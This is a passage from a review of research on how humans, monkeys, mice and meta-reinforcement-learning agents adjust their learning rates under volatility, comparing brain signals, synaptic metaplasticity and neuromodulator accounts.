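A decoder predicted the networks' choices from their activity almost perfectly when they stayed with an arm and 70% of the time when they switched, compared with 25% by chance. Tuzsus and colleagues conclude that switching was not purely random. The result supports that conclusion for randomness in the final choice, which comes after the activity that the decoder uses. But computation noise enters the activity itself, so a switch caused by this noise could be as easy to decode as one caused by the network's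 memory of past rewards.

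## Volatility signals and learning rates in human and monkey brains

Wang and colleagues modelled their 2018 experiment on a 2007 study by Behrens and colleagues, which found that people learned faster when reward probabilities kept changing. Behrens's group also found that part of the frontal lobe responded more strongly to outcomes when their Bayesian model's estimate of volatility was high. Wang's agent also learns faster when reward probabilities keep changing, but it is much less clear whether its units have anything in common with the brain signal. Later studies also differ on where in the brain that signal is.

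### Learning rates in people

Eighteen people aged 18 to 32 chose between a blue and a green rectangle, one of which was correct on each trial. In the 120-trial stable phase, blue was correct 75% of the time. In the 170-trial volatile phase, the better colour was correct 80% of the time, and which colour was better switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half the group played the volatile phase first. Each rectangle showed how many points it was worth, and the two amounts always summed to 100.

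Behrens and colleagues fitted a delta rule with a softmax and a parameter for how heavily each person weighed the probabilities against the points on offer. They used only the later part of each phase, when the Bayesian learner's volatility estimate had mostly settled. People's learning rates were higher in the volatile phase, whichever phase came first (t(17) = 2.91, two-sided p ≈ 0.01). The group averages appear only in a plot, on an axis from 0.05 to 0.3. The Bayesian learner's fitted rates were within one standard error of the human averages.

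Behrens and colleagues also compared how well four models predicted the choices. In "close" choices, the two options' expected points differed by less than 5, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Model of learning | Learning parameters fitted to people | All choices predicted | Close choices predicted | Log likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian learner, gradual drift | 0 | 87% | 76% | −1,432 |
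| Bayesian learner, sudden jumps | 0 | 87% | 76% | −1,435 |
| Delta rule, one rate per phase | 36 | 86% | 73% | −1,478 |
| Delta rule, one rate per person | 18 | 85% | 69% | −1,516 |

The differences in fit are small for any single choice. Across 18 people with 290 trials each, the Bayesian learner assigned a typical probability of 0.76 to the choice the person made, compared with 0.75 for the delta rule with one learning rate per person. But these differences add up over thousands of choices, and the Bayesian learner had no learning parameters fitted to the data.

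The third row is the most informative about fast and slow adjustment. A delta rule with one rate per phase can learn faster throughout the volatile phase, but it can't speed up after a suspected swap and then slow down again. The Bayesian learner can, and it predicted people's behavior better, so people probably adjusted their learning rates within phases too. This evidence is indirect, because the two models also differ in other ways.

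The difference in learning rate between volatile and stable conditions varies greatly across studies. In *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, the average learning rate of 47 people was 0.68 in a volatile condition and 0.03 in a stable one, and the ideal rate for the volatile condition was 0.75. In *Catecholaminergic modulation of meta-learning*, the learning rates of participants who took a placebo did not differ significantly between volatile and stable phases. Their rates were generally above the ideal, especially in stable phases, as if they overestimated volatility. According to the paper, its task demanded more learning than earlier ones did.

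Expectations also affect learning rates. *The Impact of Prior Beliefs about Volatility on Adaptive Behavior* (2026) found lower learning rates in people who wrongly believed that an environment with reversals was stable. Oddly, the raw choices showed that people tended to start adapting to a reversal earlier when they expected stability, so the fitted rate doesn't capture everything that the belief changed. The DeepMind agent's expectations came entirely from its training, which is one reason to be careful when comparing its learning rates with those of people who had just read instructions.

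### The cingulate signal

In a second experiment, Behrens and colleagues had 20 people play the game in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. They excluded two people because of problems with the data. Each person played 60 stable and 60 volatile trials, with swaps every 20 trials in the volatile phase. The delay between the decision and the outcome varied so that the experimenters could distinguish the neural responses to each.

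The researchers ran the Bayesian learner on the outcomes each person saw and took its most probable value for volatility on every trial. They then looked for brain regions whose response to an outcome grew with this value, and found one in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. The effect appeared only while people were looking at the outcome, which is when a learner has to decide how much weight to give it.

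Because the experimenters expected an effect in this region, they set their threshold for a search of only its 3,800 voxels, the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain. Forty-two of these voxels passed. Nothing elsewhere would have passed the same threshold, although a search of the whole brain would have required a stricter one.

The effect hardly changed when the analysis included ten other possible explanations, among them reaction time, the size of the prediction error and the variance of recent rewards. This control is stricter than the one for the agent's units, which left out surprise. However, the Bayesian learner's uncertainty about the reward probability also predicted the cingulate signal. When Behrens and colleagues put volatility and uncertainty into the same analysis, each explained part of the signal, so it may reflect high uncertainty as well as high volatility.

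The cingulate signal's connection with learning is weaker than its connection with volatility. In the scanner, where people did fewer trials, the difference in learning rate between phases was only a trend. People with a larger volatility effect in the cingulate did have higher learning rates (r² = 0.27), but with 18 people the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.07 to 0.79. The correlation is also with each person's average rate over both phases, but if the cingulate signal adjusts the learning rate, it should predict how much the rate rises from the stable phase to the volatile one.

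The experiment also doesn't show that the cingulate stores the volatility estimate. The analysis filtered out signals that changed more slowly than about once every 100 seconds, as fMRI analyses usually do to remove scanner drift. Each phase lasted about 20 minutes, so the filter would have removed nearly all of any steady activity that held a volatility estimate throughout a phase. Behrens and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't necessarily mean this region computes or stores volatility.

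They cite an earlier lesion study as evidence that the anterior cingulate matters to learning. After damage to part of this region, macaques based each choice on the most recent outcome alone. This evidence is more persuasive than a correlation because it comes from an intervention. An animal that uses only the last outcome behaves like a delta rule with a learning rate of α = 1, but the damage could have caused this by destroying the memory of earlier outcomes, without affecting any mechanism that sets the learning rate.

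### Other candidate regions

Attempts to confirm the cingulate finding have had mixed results. *The influence of the noradrenergic system on optimal control of neural plasticity* describes an earlier experiment by Silvetti and colleagues in which the anterior cingulate was more active in a stable but highly unpredictable environment than in a volatile one. Prediction errors were largest, on average, in the unpredictable environment, so the region may have been responding to those errors. In the experiment by Behrens and colleagues, the better colour was correct 75% or 80% of the time, so the two phases were almost equally noisy. The two findings are compatible if the region responds to both prediction errors and volatility, but then a strong cingulate response does not reliably indicate volatility.

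In *Functionally Dissociable Influences on Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* (2014), McGuire, Nassar and colleagues separated three influences on learning rate. Volunteers in a spatial prediction task changed their beliefs more when an outcome was surprising, when they were uncertain, and when the outcome came with a reward, even though the reward gave them no reason to learn more. Surprise correlated with activity in the visual cortex, and uncertainty with activity in anterior prefrontal and parietal areas. Activity in the dorsomedial frontal cortex, which adjoins the anterior cingulate, reflected all three influences and predicted how much people changed their beliefs. Activity in such a region might well correlate with volatility in an experiment that varied only volatility.

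In *An insula-frontostriatal network mediates flexible cognitive control*, Jiang, Beck and colleagues (2015) found a volatility signal in the anterior insula, a fold of cortex beneath the frontal and temporal lobes. In a task with no rewards to track, 21 volunteers judged whether a face was male or female while ignoring the word "male" or "female" printed over it. They took 458 milliseconds when the word didn't match the face and 418 when it did. In stable runs of 80 trials, the proportion of mismatches stayed at 20% or 80%, while in volatile runs it alternated between the two every 20 trials. The volunteers could therefore learn how much interference to expect.

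Jiang and colleagues built a model of a learner whose learning rate depends on its volatility estimate. The model explained people's response speeds better than learners with one or two fixed rates. Activity in the insula, the neighbouring frontal cortex and several other areas, including the amygdala, rose with the model's learning rate. In the left insula and its surroundings, 28 of the 77 small groups of voxels that tracked the learning rate also tracked the model's prediction error, which it uses to update the rate. The caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, appeared to predict the next mismatch, and its predictions changed faster when the model's learning rate was high.

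The insula did not track the model's uncertainty, whereas the cingulate did in the 2007 experiment. But Jiang and colleagues use "volatility" and "learning rate" interchangeably because one determines the other in their model, so their data can't show which of the two the insula represents. The same ambiguity affects the agent's units. The higher learning rate in volatile runs was also a property of the model, estimated from response times and the sequence of trials, whereas Behrens and colleagues could use choices that depended directly on what people had learned.

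Simoens and colleagues scanned people's brains during their crab task and linked the learning rates people remembered for each island to a third region, the orbitofrontal cortex, which is the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes. The islands differed in noise, so the signal isn't evidence about volatility, but it relates to a slow adjustment of the learning rate. The cingulate and insula studies did not separate slow adjustments from fast ones.

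### Recordings from monkeys

Researchers can record single neurons in monkeys, which gives a closer parallel to the units of a network. Massi, Donahue and Lee (2018), in *Volatility facilitates value updating in the prefrontal cortex*, compared blocks with fixed reward probabilities to blocks where they changed. The monkeys' fitted learning rates were 0.22 in the volatile blocks and 0.01 and 0.02 in the stable ones, where recent outcomes had almost no effect on choices.

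Rates that low are reasonable for a learner that knows the options well. An ideal learner that is certain an option never changes reaches a learning rate of 0.02 after 47 outcomes and 0.01 after 97. The contrast may therefore partly reflect how familiar the monkeys were with the stable options, as well as any estimate of volatility.

Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex held information about the outcomes of earlier choices for longer in volatile blocks. We should expect this at the monkeys' learning rates, because roughly the last dozen outcomes all have more weight in a volatile block than in a stable one. A higher learning rate makes old outcomes fade faster, but it also gives each outcome more weight to begin with. At a learning rate of 0.22, an outcome from five trials back still has a weight of 0.06, whereas at 0.01 even the latest outcome has a weight of only 0.01.

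In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, volatility strengthened signals about the previously rewarded target's current location, but not its earlier location. Only the current location is useful for the next choice. Massi and colleagues conclude that volatility regulates how the prefrontal cortex handles information about choices and rewards. Volatility changed how strongly these neurons represented outcomes and locations, which is different from neurons representing volatility itself.

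Volatility can also affect choices without changing how fast an animal learns. In *Flexible combination of reward information across primates*, Farashahi, Donahue and colleagues studied people and monkeys choosing between options that displayed the amount of reward but not its probability. Volatility changed how much weight they gave the displayed amount relative to the learned probability, and also changed how neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex encoded the amount. The 2018 agent could likewise have changed how it weighed the points on offer.

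A more recent recording study, *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (Sun, Comrie and colleagues, 2026), examines a different kind of change, in which rewards run out and later return, as food and water do in nature. An animal can learn when these changes will come because its own visits help cause them. It can then anticipate them without raising its learning rate, so results from this setting will not transfer directly to volatile bandits.

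### Comparing the agent with the brain

| | Agent (2018) | People (2007) | Monkeys (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate under volatility | higher | higher | higher |
| Size of the change | plotted only | plotted only | 0.01 and 0.02 to 0.22 |
| What researchers recorded | all 48 units | blood oxygen across the brain | single prefrontal neurons |
| Extent of the volatility effect | 37% of units | 42 of 3,800 cingulate voxels | changes in two prefrontal areas |
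| Type of signal | activity differs between calm and volatile halves | response to outcomes grows with estimated volatility | outcome signals last longer |

The results for humans, monkeys and the agent clearly agree only on the direction of the change in learning rate. Wang and colleagues did not fit their agent to human data and aimed only to reproduce qualitative patterns, so little can be inferred from the size of its learning rates. The monkeys' rates rose at least elevenfold, but results from human studies range from no significant change to a more than twentyfold increase, so almost any increase in the agent would fall within the range of the monkey and human results.

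It is also hard to compare how quickly the learning rates adjust, because researchers summarised both sets by block. *Computational models of adaptive behavior and prefrontal cortex*, a review, cites evidence that both monkeys and people change how they learn in the trials around a reversal. Researchers could line up the agent's sliding-window fits with its reversals to look for the same effect. However, the agent had far more experience, with 8 million training trials before the test, while the people in the 2007 experiment completed 290 trials in all.

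The extent of the signal is the least comparable of all. A voxel in the 2007 scans was a cube with 3-millimetre sides, which in the cortex contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. The scanner detects their combined demand for blood, and individual neurons can behave very differently from the total. If nine of the agent's units became more active in response to volatility and another nine became less active to the same degree, all 18 would count towards the 37%. But their average activity would not change, so a scanner that measured only the average would not detect the response.

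Conversely, a regional average can show an effect that is too small to find in any single neuron. If volatility raised the activity of 100,000 neurons by only a hundredth of each neuron's standard deviation, and the neurons varied independently, their average would rise by about three of its own standard deviations, which is easy to detect. A regional signal therefore doesn't tell us what share of neurons respond to volatility. The number of voxels also depends on the threshold, and a slightly more lenient one would have raised the count from 42 to 163.

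The fMRI analysis was also better protected against false positives than the count of the agent's units. It corrected for the similarity between successive measurements and tested whether the effect pointed the same way across 18 people. Half of them had the volatile phase first, so a steady drift would tend to cancel out. The count of the agent's units had neither protection. In this respect, the evidence for a volatility signal is better in people than in the agent, even though the agent's activity can be read without measurement error.

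The agent can't help explain why the signal appears in one region and not another, because its 48 units form one fully connected network that represents the prefrontal cortex together with the parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus connected to it. No unit corresponds to the anterior cingulate. Wang and colleagues recognise this limitation and name the division of labour between prefrontal regions as an important next step. Their circuit doesn't include the insula, so a volatility signal there neither supports nor contradicts their model.

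A fairer comparison would apply the same analysis to the agent and the brain. For example, researchers could sum the agent's activity after each outcome, blur it over time as blood flow does, and test whether it grows with the Bayesian learner's volatility estimate. To match the monkey study, they could measure for how many trials an outcome can still be decoded from the agent's units in calm and volatile blocks. Both analyses need only the frozen network and its recorded activity.

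### When noise changes too

The 2007 experiment and the agent's test both left outcome noise almost constant. Pulcu and Browning varied noise separately from volatility in their 2025 study. Participants chose between two shapes, each bringing both a win and a loss of up to £1. In volatile blocks, the average amount jumped between a low and a high range every 9 to 15 trials. In noisy blocks, individual amounts varied around the average with a standard deviation of 35 pence instead of 5. Because noise and volatility produced a similar spread of amounts, participants had to tell them apart by the order of the outcomes.

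Learning rates clearly rose with volatility (p < 0.001), while noise had no significant overall effect (p = 0.43). But the two interacted (p = 0.006), as the separate comparisons show:

| What increased | Under which condition | Change in people's learning rate | Ideal change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility | low noise | clear rise | rise |
| Volatility | high noise | slight rise, not significant | rise |
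| Noise | high volatility | slight fall, not significant | fall |
| Noise | low volatility | rise (p = 0.03) | fall |

The real mistake is in the last row, where people learned faster from less informative outcomes. The third row also falls well short of the ideal. If we treat the jumps as gradual drift with the same average variance, the Kalman filter's gain in volatile blocks drops from about 0.8 with low noise to about 0.25 with high noise, a difference that should be easy to detect.

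To explain the pattern, Pulcu and Browning started with a Bayesian learner that tracks volatility and noise on a fine grid of possible values. They then made the grid coarser until the learner's choices best matched each participant's. At the extreme, the learner could only classify volatility and noise as high or low. The best match had a coarser grid for noise than for volatility, and this learner often labelled noisy trials as volatile. When Pulcu and Browning sorted trials by the coarse learner's estimates instead of the true block types, people's learning rates rose with estimated volatility and fell with estimated noise. People may therefore adjust their learning rates correctly for the volatility and noise they believe are present, even when those beliefs are wrong.

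This explanation is somewhat circular, as Pulcu and Browning acknowledge, because they chose the coarseness to fit the same choices that it then explained. They offer two checks. The pattern did not appear when they made the learner's estimate of the average amount coarser instead of its estimates of noise and volatility. The coarse learner's noise estimate also explained some variation in pupil size that the original learner's did not, though only just significantly (p = 0.04). Its volatility estimate explained no further variation. The account is plausible, but it needs to be tested on data that were not used in the fit.

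Pulcu and Browning know of no brain study that varied volatility and noise separately and found a distinct signal for each. The same gap exists for the agents, because neither the DeepMind experiments nor those of Findling and Wyart measured the learning rate after raising the noise while holding volatility constant.

The 2018 agent might avoid confusing noise with volatility, a mistake that Pulcu and Browning believe people make, because only the calm state had any noise in its training. Suppose the better arm pays 60% of the time throughout an episode, instead of 75%, and never swaps. For the ideal learner with this training, each outcome would on average make the calm state more likely by a factor of 1.18, compared with 1.20 for the 75% arm. An agent that resembled this learner would keep treating the noisier episode as calm and keep its learning rate low. If its learning rate rose sharply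 instead, the agent would be confusing noise with volatility.

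## Activity, synapses and neuromodulators as rival explanations in the brain

A frozen agent has only its activity to learn with. A brain also has synapses that keep changing during a task, and chemical signals that can alter how much they change, so a higher learning rate in a volatile block could have at least three causes. Recurrent activity could do all the work, as it does in the agents. Synapses could become easier or harder to change depending on their own history, which neuroscientists call metaplasticity. Or a neuromodulator could act as a dial for the learning rate. (Neuromodulators are chemicals such as dopamine and noradrenaline, which small groups of cells release across large parts of the brain.)

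One question is where the brain stores its current estimate of reward. A separate question is what determines how far an outcome moves that estimate. Most of the evidence bears on only one of these questions.

### Blocking plasticity in mice

The best evidence for the activity account comes from an experiment that partly blocked synaptic plasticity in one brain region. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, trained mice to lick one of two spouts for water. One spout was more likely to hold water, and the better spout changed every 60 to 80 trials without a cue. Over weeks of daily sessions, the mice relied increasingly on recent rewards.

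To find out whether this improvement needed synaptic change, the experimenters used a light-activated inhibitor of CaMKII, an enzyme that synapses need in order to strengthen. The light prevents new strengthening but leaves earlier changes in place. They used it in two ways:

- **During training.** Five mice received the light for three seconds after every choice, for 30 sessions. In the first five days they did as well as five control mice. After that they fell behind, choosing the better spout less often and relying less on recent rewards.
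- **After training.** Five other mice first became experts without the light, then received it in every other session. It made no detectable difference to how they used recent rewards.

We would expect this if the orbitofrontal cortex worked like a meta-RL agent, with slow synaptic change as the outer loop and activity as the inner loop. The inhibitor didn't alter the neurons' firing, so the slower training probably wasn't caused by unhealthy neurons. The result in experts is less secure because it is a null result from five mice, the inhibitor doesn't block every form of plasticity, and synapses outside the orbitofrontal cortex could still change.

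Hattori and colleagues also silenced the region between trials, on about 13% of trials. The mice then almost stopped using reward history and relied on a habitual preference for one side. Their use of reward history largely recovered on the trials that followed.

That recovery counts against the simplest version of the activity account. If the estimate had existed only in the activity of orbitofrontal neurons, silencing them should have erased it, as a reset erases what an agent has learned. Unless enough activity survived the silencing, the mice must have kept the estimate somewhere else, either in the activity of other regions or in synapses. Hattori and colleagues expect other regions to help maintain it. Their experiment shows that the mice needed orbitofrontal activity to use what they had learned, but not that this activity stored it.

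For comparison, the researchers trained five networks of ungated recurrent units on the same task. The networks' weights changed only between sessions, each of which lasted 500 trials. Both the mice and the networks came to use reward history more, and their use of it became more consistent from session to session. In both, a decoder could read action values from the activity, along directions that became more stable with training.

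The networks matched the mice only partly. An uncollected reward stayed at its spout, so a spout became more likely to hold a reward the longer it went unvisited. The networks exploited this by alternating between spouts, but the mice did not. Training also strengthened the signal that should drive the choice, the difference in value between left and right, in the networks but not in the mice.

The blocks were always about the same length, so neither the mice nor the networks needed to change their learning rate. The experiment therefore tests whether ordinary learning within a session needs plasticity, but not whether adjusting to volatility does. A follow-up could test this by giving expert mice short blocks in some sessions and long ones in others, with and without the inhibitor.

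Recordings alone are unlikely to show which explanation is right. *Choice-selective sequences dominate in cortical relative to thalamic inputs to NAc* describes two models of how mice learn a probabilistic reversal task. Both are built around the recorded activity of neurons that project from the frontal cortex to the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. One model learned by changing its synapses and the other through slow changes in activity, but both reproduced the behaviour and the recordings.

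### Changing what an outcome does to activity

The same outcome can also affect neural activity differently as an animal learns how its environment works. Sun and colleagues recorded from the medial prefrontal cortex of four rats in a maze with three patches, each containing two reward ports. A port's reward probability fell each time a rat returned to it from the other port in the same patch, and recovered only once the rat left for another patch. A reward therefore indicated that the port was worth remembering, but also that its patch was running out.

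The researchers decoded what they call switch value from the activity, a measure of how attractive it was to leave the current patch. On the first day, a reward lowered this value and an unrewarded visit raised it, as in ordinary learning from prediction errors. By days five to seven, it tended to rise even after a reward. In three of the four rats, it also came to drop more sharply when the rat returned to a patch that had had time to recover, before the rat found out whether the port would give a reward.

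The earlier test for trained agents measured the gap between an agent's preferences after a win and after a loss. In these rats, the equivalent gap in neural activity shrank over several days, although the rats still used rewards to learn which patches were best. This supports the idea that experience changes the dynamics through which outcomes affect choice.

The study by Sun and colleagues gives less support to the idea that activity alone can change the weight of an outcome within minutes. The change took days, which is long enough for synapses to change, and the researchers did not measure or block synaptic change. They also did not alter the activity to test whether this would affect the rats' choices.

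### Synapses that become harder to change

In the metaplasticity account, synapses store both the estimate and the learning rate. Iigaya (2016) developed such a model in *Adaptive learning and decision-making under uncertainty by metaplastic synapses*, starting from synapses that are either weak or strong.

Let f be the fraction of strong synapses that favour one option. After a reward for choosing it, each weak synapse has a probability α of becoming strong, so on average f rises by α(1 − f). After a choice without reward, each strong synapse has the same probability of becoming weak, so f falls by αf. Both cases fit a single formula:

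f becomes f + α(r − f)

This is the delta rule again, with a learning rate equal to the probability that a synapse changes. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Learning and Choice Under Uncertainty* (2025) uses the same equivalence, treating the proportion of strong synapses as the estimated value of an option.

The synapses in Iigaya's model also have several levels of plasticity. A synapse changes strength easily at the top level and less easily at each deeper level. Outcomes that agree with its current strength can move it to a deeper level. The effective learning rate is the average probability of change over all synapses.

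Suppose there are four levels, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. If 70% of synapses are at the deepest level and 10% at each of the others, the learning rate is 0.13. If 70% are at the top level instead, it is 0.39. The fraction of strong synapses, and therefore the estimate, could be the same in both cases. The synapses, like the agents' hidden state, can therefore store more than the estimate.

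On their own, such synapses adapt in only one direction. In a stable environment they sink to deeper levels, which makes the estimate steadier, but they then respond too slowly when the environment changes. In Iigaya's simulations, the time needed to adapt grew in proportion to the length of the preceding stable period.

The model therefore also needs a surprise detector. A separate group of synapses with fixed learning rates tracks the overall reward rate over short and long timescales. The detector learns how far apart the short-term and long-term averages usually are. When the short-term average falls much further below the long-term average than usual, the detector sends a signal that makes the synapses in the decision network easier to change. The signal stops once the detector has adjusted to the larger gap, and the synapses can then begin to stabilize again.

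With both parts in place, the effective learning rate was higher in short blocks than in long ones, and it jumped after each change and then declined. When Iigaya varied the block length, the rate stayed close to the best fixed rate for each length without any retuning. The model matched the Bayesian learner of Behrens and colleagues almost exactly, though it adapted slightly more slowly after very long blocks.

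Here too, a higher average learning rate in short blocks is weak evidence of a volatility estimate. The synapses' depth mainly reflects how long the environment has been calm, and short blocks give them less time to reach the deeper states, where they change more slowly. We could separate a volatility estimate from this effect by comparing learning rates the same number of trials after a change, between runs of short blocks and runs of long ones.

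The main arguments for the model are that it works and that it accounts for a finding about long-term memory. Pigeons had a long session with two equally good options, then sessions in which one was better. At the start of each new session, they drifted back towards their old preference. After longer breaks, the old preference was weaker and the birds adapted faster. In the model, deep synapses preserve the old preference during the break, while shallower ones lose what they have stored. An agent that loses its hidden state between episodes has no comparable mechanism.

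There is no direct evidence yet that synapses in decision circuits behave this way. Iigaya's main prediction is that a synapse at full strength after 100 rewarded trials should be harder to weaken after 1,000, even though its strength hasn't changed. Iigaya also doesn't specify how the surprise detector is wired. The particular arrangement of levels may not matter much, since Khorsand and Soltani (2017), in *Optimal structure of metaplasticity for adaptive learning*, found other arrangements that combine quick adaptation with precise estimates. In these arrangements, many synapses are in reserve states where feedback can't change their strength, and only a smaller group responds quickly.

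### A brainstem signal that sets the learning rate

The neuromodulator account separates the learner from the part that sets its learning rate. In the model that Silvetti, Vassena and colleagues (2018) describe in *Dorsal anterior cingulate-brainstem ensemble as a reinforcement meta-learner*, the anterior cingulate cortex learns the values of actions with a delta rule. It passes its estimates and prediction errors to the locus coeruleus, the small brainstem nucleus that supplies most of the brain's noradrenaline. The locus coeruleus calculates a learning rate and sends it back:

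learning rate = (v − v̄)²/δ̄²

Here v is the current estimate, v̄ is a running average of earlier estimates, and δ̄ is a running average of the size of prediction errors. The model sets any result below 0.2 to 0.2 and any result above 1 to 1.

The formula roughly approximates the Kalman gain. The numerator estimates how much the hidden reward probability has been moving, and the denominator estimates the total variability. Noise makes the estimate fluctuate and increases the errors, so both terms grow and the ratio hardly rises. After a real change, the estimate keeps moving in one direction, away from its running average.

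Take an arm that has been paying with probability 0.8 and then loses six times in a row. Applying the equations to this arm alone, and leaving out the rest of the model, gives these values:

| Losses in a row | Estimate | Learning rate for the next outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.98 |

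The change-point learner's rate peaked after three or four losses and then fell. This rate is still rising after six, when there is little left to learn, and a single win would now move the estimate almost to 1. The minimum of 0.2 is also a limitation, because it rules out the rates of 0.01 and 0.02 that Massi and colleagues found in monkeys in stable blocks.

Silvetti and colleagues ran the full model in three environments: one stable, one stable but noisier (both options gave a reward 60% of the time), and one volatile. The learning rate rose only in the volatile environment, but the simulated cingulate was most active in the noisier one, where prediction errors were largest.

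This could reconcile the conflicting reports about volatility signals in the cingulate, since the cingulate would respond to errors in general and the locus coeruleus to volatility. Human pupil size is consistent with this account. Pupils widen with activity in the locus coeruleus, among other things, and in an earlier experiment with the same three environments they were widest in the volatile one. But the model was built with such findings in mind. It also predicts that damage to the cingulate should disrupt the brainstem's control of the learning rate, which is a harder test.

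### What methylphenidate did

Drugs provide a causal test of the neuromodulator account. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, blocks the reuptake of dopamine and noradrenaline, so both stay active for longer. In *Catecholaminergic modulation of meta-learning*, 102 people played a two-armed bandit once after 20 mg of the drug and once after a placebo, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which had been given. The task alternated between stable phases and phases in which the probabilities changed every 10 to 30 trials.

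| | Learning rate, stable | Learning rate, volatile | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Methylphenidate | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Best rates for the task | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

The drug increased the difference in learning rate between phases (p = 0.015) rather than speeding up learning overall. Its effect within either phase alone was not significant. On the drug, the difference between phases was about right for the task, but both rates were still far too high. People picked the better option 69% of the time with or without the drug.

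The fitted learning rates need careful interpretation because the model used one inverse temperature for both phases of a session, so a change in choice consistency could have appeared as a change in learning rate. A simpler measure, how often people repeated a winning choice and abandoned a losing one, showed the same drug effect. But on that measure people adjusted to volatility even on placebo, so it would be wrong to conclude that the drug gave them a new ability.

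Participants also saw advice on each trial, which had its own stable and volatile phases. The drug had no significant effect on how they learned about the advice. This is weak evidence against a single brain-wide control of learning rate, because the best learning rates for the two kinds of phase were 0.17 and 0.19, so participants had little reason to adjust.

The experiment makes it likely that dopamine or noradrenaline affects the adjustment, but it doesn't show which one or how. Noradrenaline could signal that conditions have changed. Dopamine could help the prefrontal cortex learn the structure of the task, as in the theory behind the DeepMind agents. Another theory, very close to Iigaya's surprise detector, is that bursts of dopamine carry a recent average of reward, the background level of dopamine carries a longer one, and the learning rate depends on the difference between the two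 averages.

Serotonin is another candidate. Matias, Lottem and colleagues found that serotonin neurons in mice responded both when outcomes were better than expected and when they were worse, as a surprise signal should (*Activity patterns of serotonin neurons underlying cognitive flexibility*, 2017). Iigaya, Fonseca and colleagues found that stimulating serotonin neurons affected how fast mice learned from rewards (*An effect of serotonergic stimulation on learning rates for rewards*, 2018).

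The effect appeared only in choices that the mice made after a long pause, which reflected many earlier outcomes. After a short pause, the mice repeated a choice that had just won and switched after a loss. One animal may therefore use two memories in the same task, perhaps a brief one in activity and a longer one in synapses. A single fitted learning rate would blend the two.

### Learned settings in people

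A learner with more than one kind of memory could adjust its learning rate quickly after a surprise and also remember which rate usually suits a place. Two studies suggest that people do both.

Simoens, Verguts and Braem (2024), in *Learning environment-specific learning rates*, had people play slot machines in two casinos. The better machine stayed the same for a whole block in one casino and changed every 16 to 24 trials in the other. The casino could switch from one trial to the next, so people could not simply learn faster for a while and then slower. They still had higher learning rates in the volatile casino in all three experiments. In the third and largest, with 129 people, the difference grew from block to block even though each block brought new machines, which suggests that people were learning something about the casinos themselves.

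Volatility may not have been the only factor. The better machine paid out 90% of the time in the volatile casino and at most 80% in the stable one, so outcomes in the volatile casino were also less noisy. The 2018 agent's training had the same confound.

In a final phase of the third experiment, both casinos became equally volatile without any announcement. If people had attached a learning rate to each casino, the old difference in learning rates should have persisted for a while, but it did so only weakly. The probability that people still learned faster from losses in the formerly volatile casino was 0.91, and wins showed no sign of a difference. After the first reversal, people were quicker to switch in the formerly volatile casino on the third and fourth trials, but this comparison was exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests.

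Simoens and colleagues' 2026 crab-fishing study is more convincing on this point because the first prediction error of each visit was, on average, equally large at every location. Any difference in how people responded to that error had to come from earlier visits. By the second half of the second experiment, the 53 participants made the largest adjustments where noise was low and the smallest where it was high. Their adjustments did not yet follow this order in the first quarter of the task.

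The model that best described people's behaviour combined a remembered starting rate for each type of location with quick adjustments in response to recent errors. So people seem to combine fast adjustment with slowly learned settings, at least for noise. The casino study provides weaker evidence that they do the same for volatility.

In brain scans from this task, the orbitofrontal signal appeared as soon as people saw where they were going, before any outcome. Simoens and colleagues suggest that the slow settings may be in synapses and the fast adjustments in activity, as Hattori's experiment would lead us to expect, but scans cannot test this. A recurrent network with a long enough memory could hold a few settings in its activity for an hour. Holding them there until the following week would be harder, so bringing people back then and measuring their first response at each location would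 help test their suggestion.

### Telling the accounts apart

Choices alone won't identify the mechanism, since all three can produce a learning rate that jumps after a change and then declines. Interventions are more promising because each mechanism, if it did the work alone, would fail in a different way:

| Intervention in an expert animal | Recurrent activity | Metaplastic synapses | Neuromodulator |
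|---|---|---|---|
| Block synaptic change during the session | learning rate still rises with volatility | no learning from outcomes | signal still rises, but has no effect if the estimate is in synapses |
| Silence the learning circuit between trials | estimate and learning rate both lost | both survive | learning rate survives if the brainstem keeps its own record |
| Hold the neuromodulator's level constant | learning rate still rises | still rises, unless the surprise signal depends on that neuromodulator | learning continues at one fixed rate |

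Hattori and colleagues carried out the first two interventions in one brain region, but without varying volatility. Methylphenidate comes closest to the third, though it raises the levels of two neuromodulators instead of holding one constant. In each case, the relevant measure is the difference in learning rate between calm and volatile blocks, because an intervention that merely makes an animal worse at the task could lower its learning rate in both.

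The accounts conflict only if each is meant to be a complete explanation. The synapses in Iigaya's model need an external surprise signal, which he suggests the balance between noradrenaline and acetylcholine could provide. A neuromodulator could also affect recurrent activity by changing how strongly neurons respond to their inputs, much as a signal from elsewhere in the network did in the earlier example of two ungated units. Hattori and colleagues already combine two of the mechanisms, proposing that synapses shape the circuit over weeks while activity carries out the learning within a session.

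The accounts differ on where an animal stores the knowledge that the last hour was volatile. Suppose a mouse finishes a long volatile session, sleeps, and meets a new pair of spouts in the same box. If its first outcomes still have more weight than they would after a calm session, the memory has survived a long interruption of task-related activity, which would favour synapses. If the difference has gone, activity or a temporary change in neuromodulator levels becomes the better explanation. Holding the neuromodulator constant during a volatile session would help to decide between those two.
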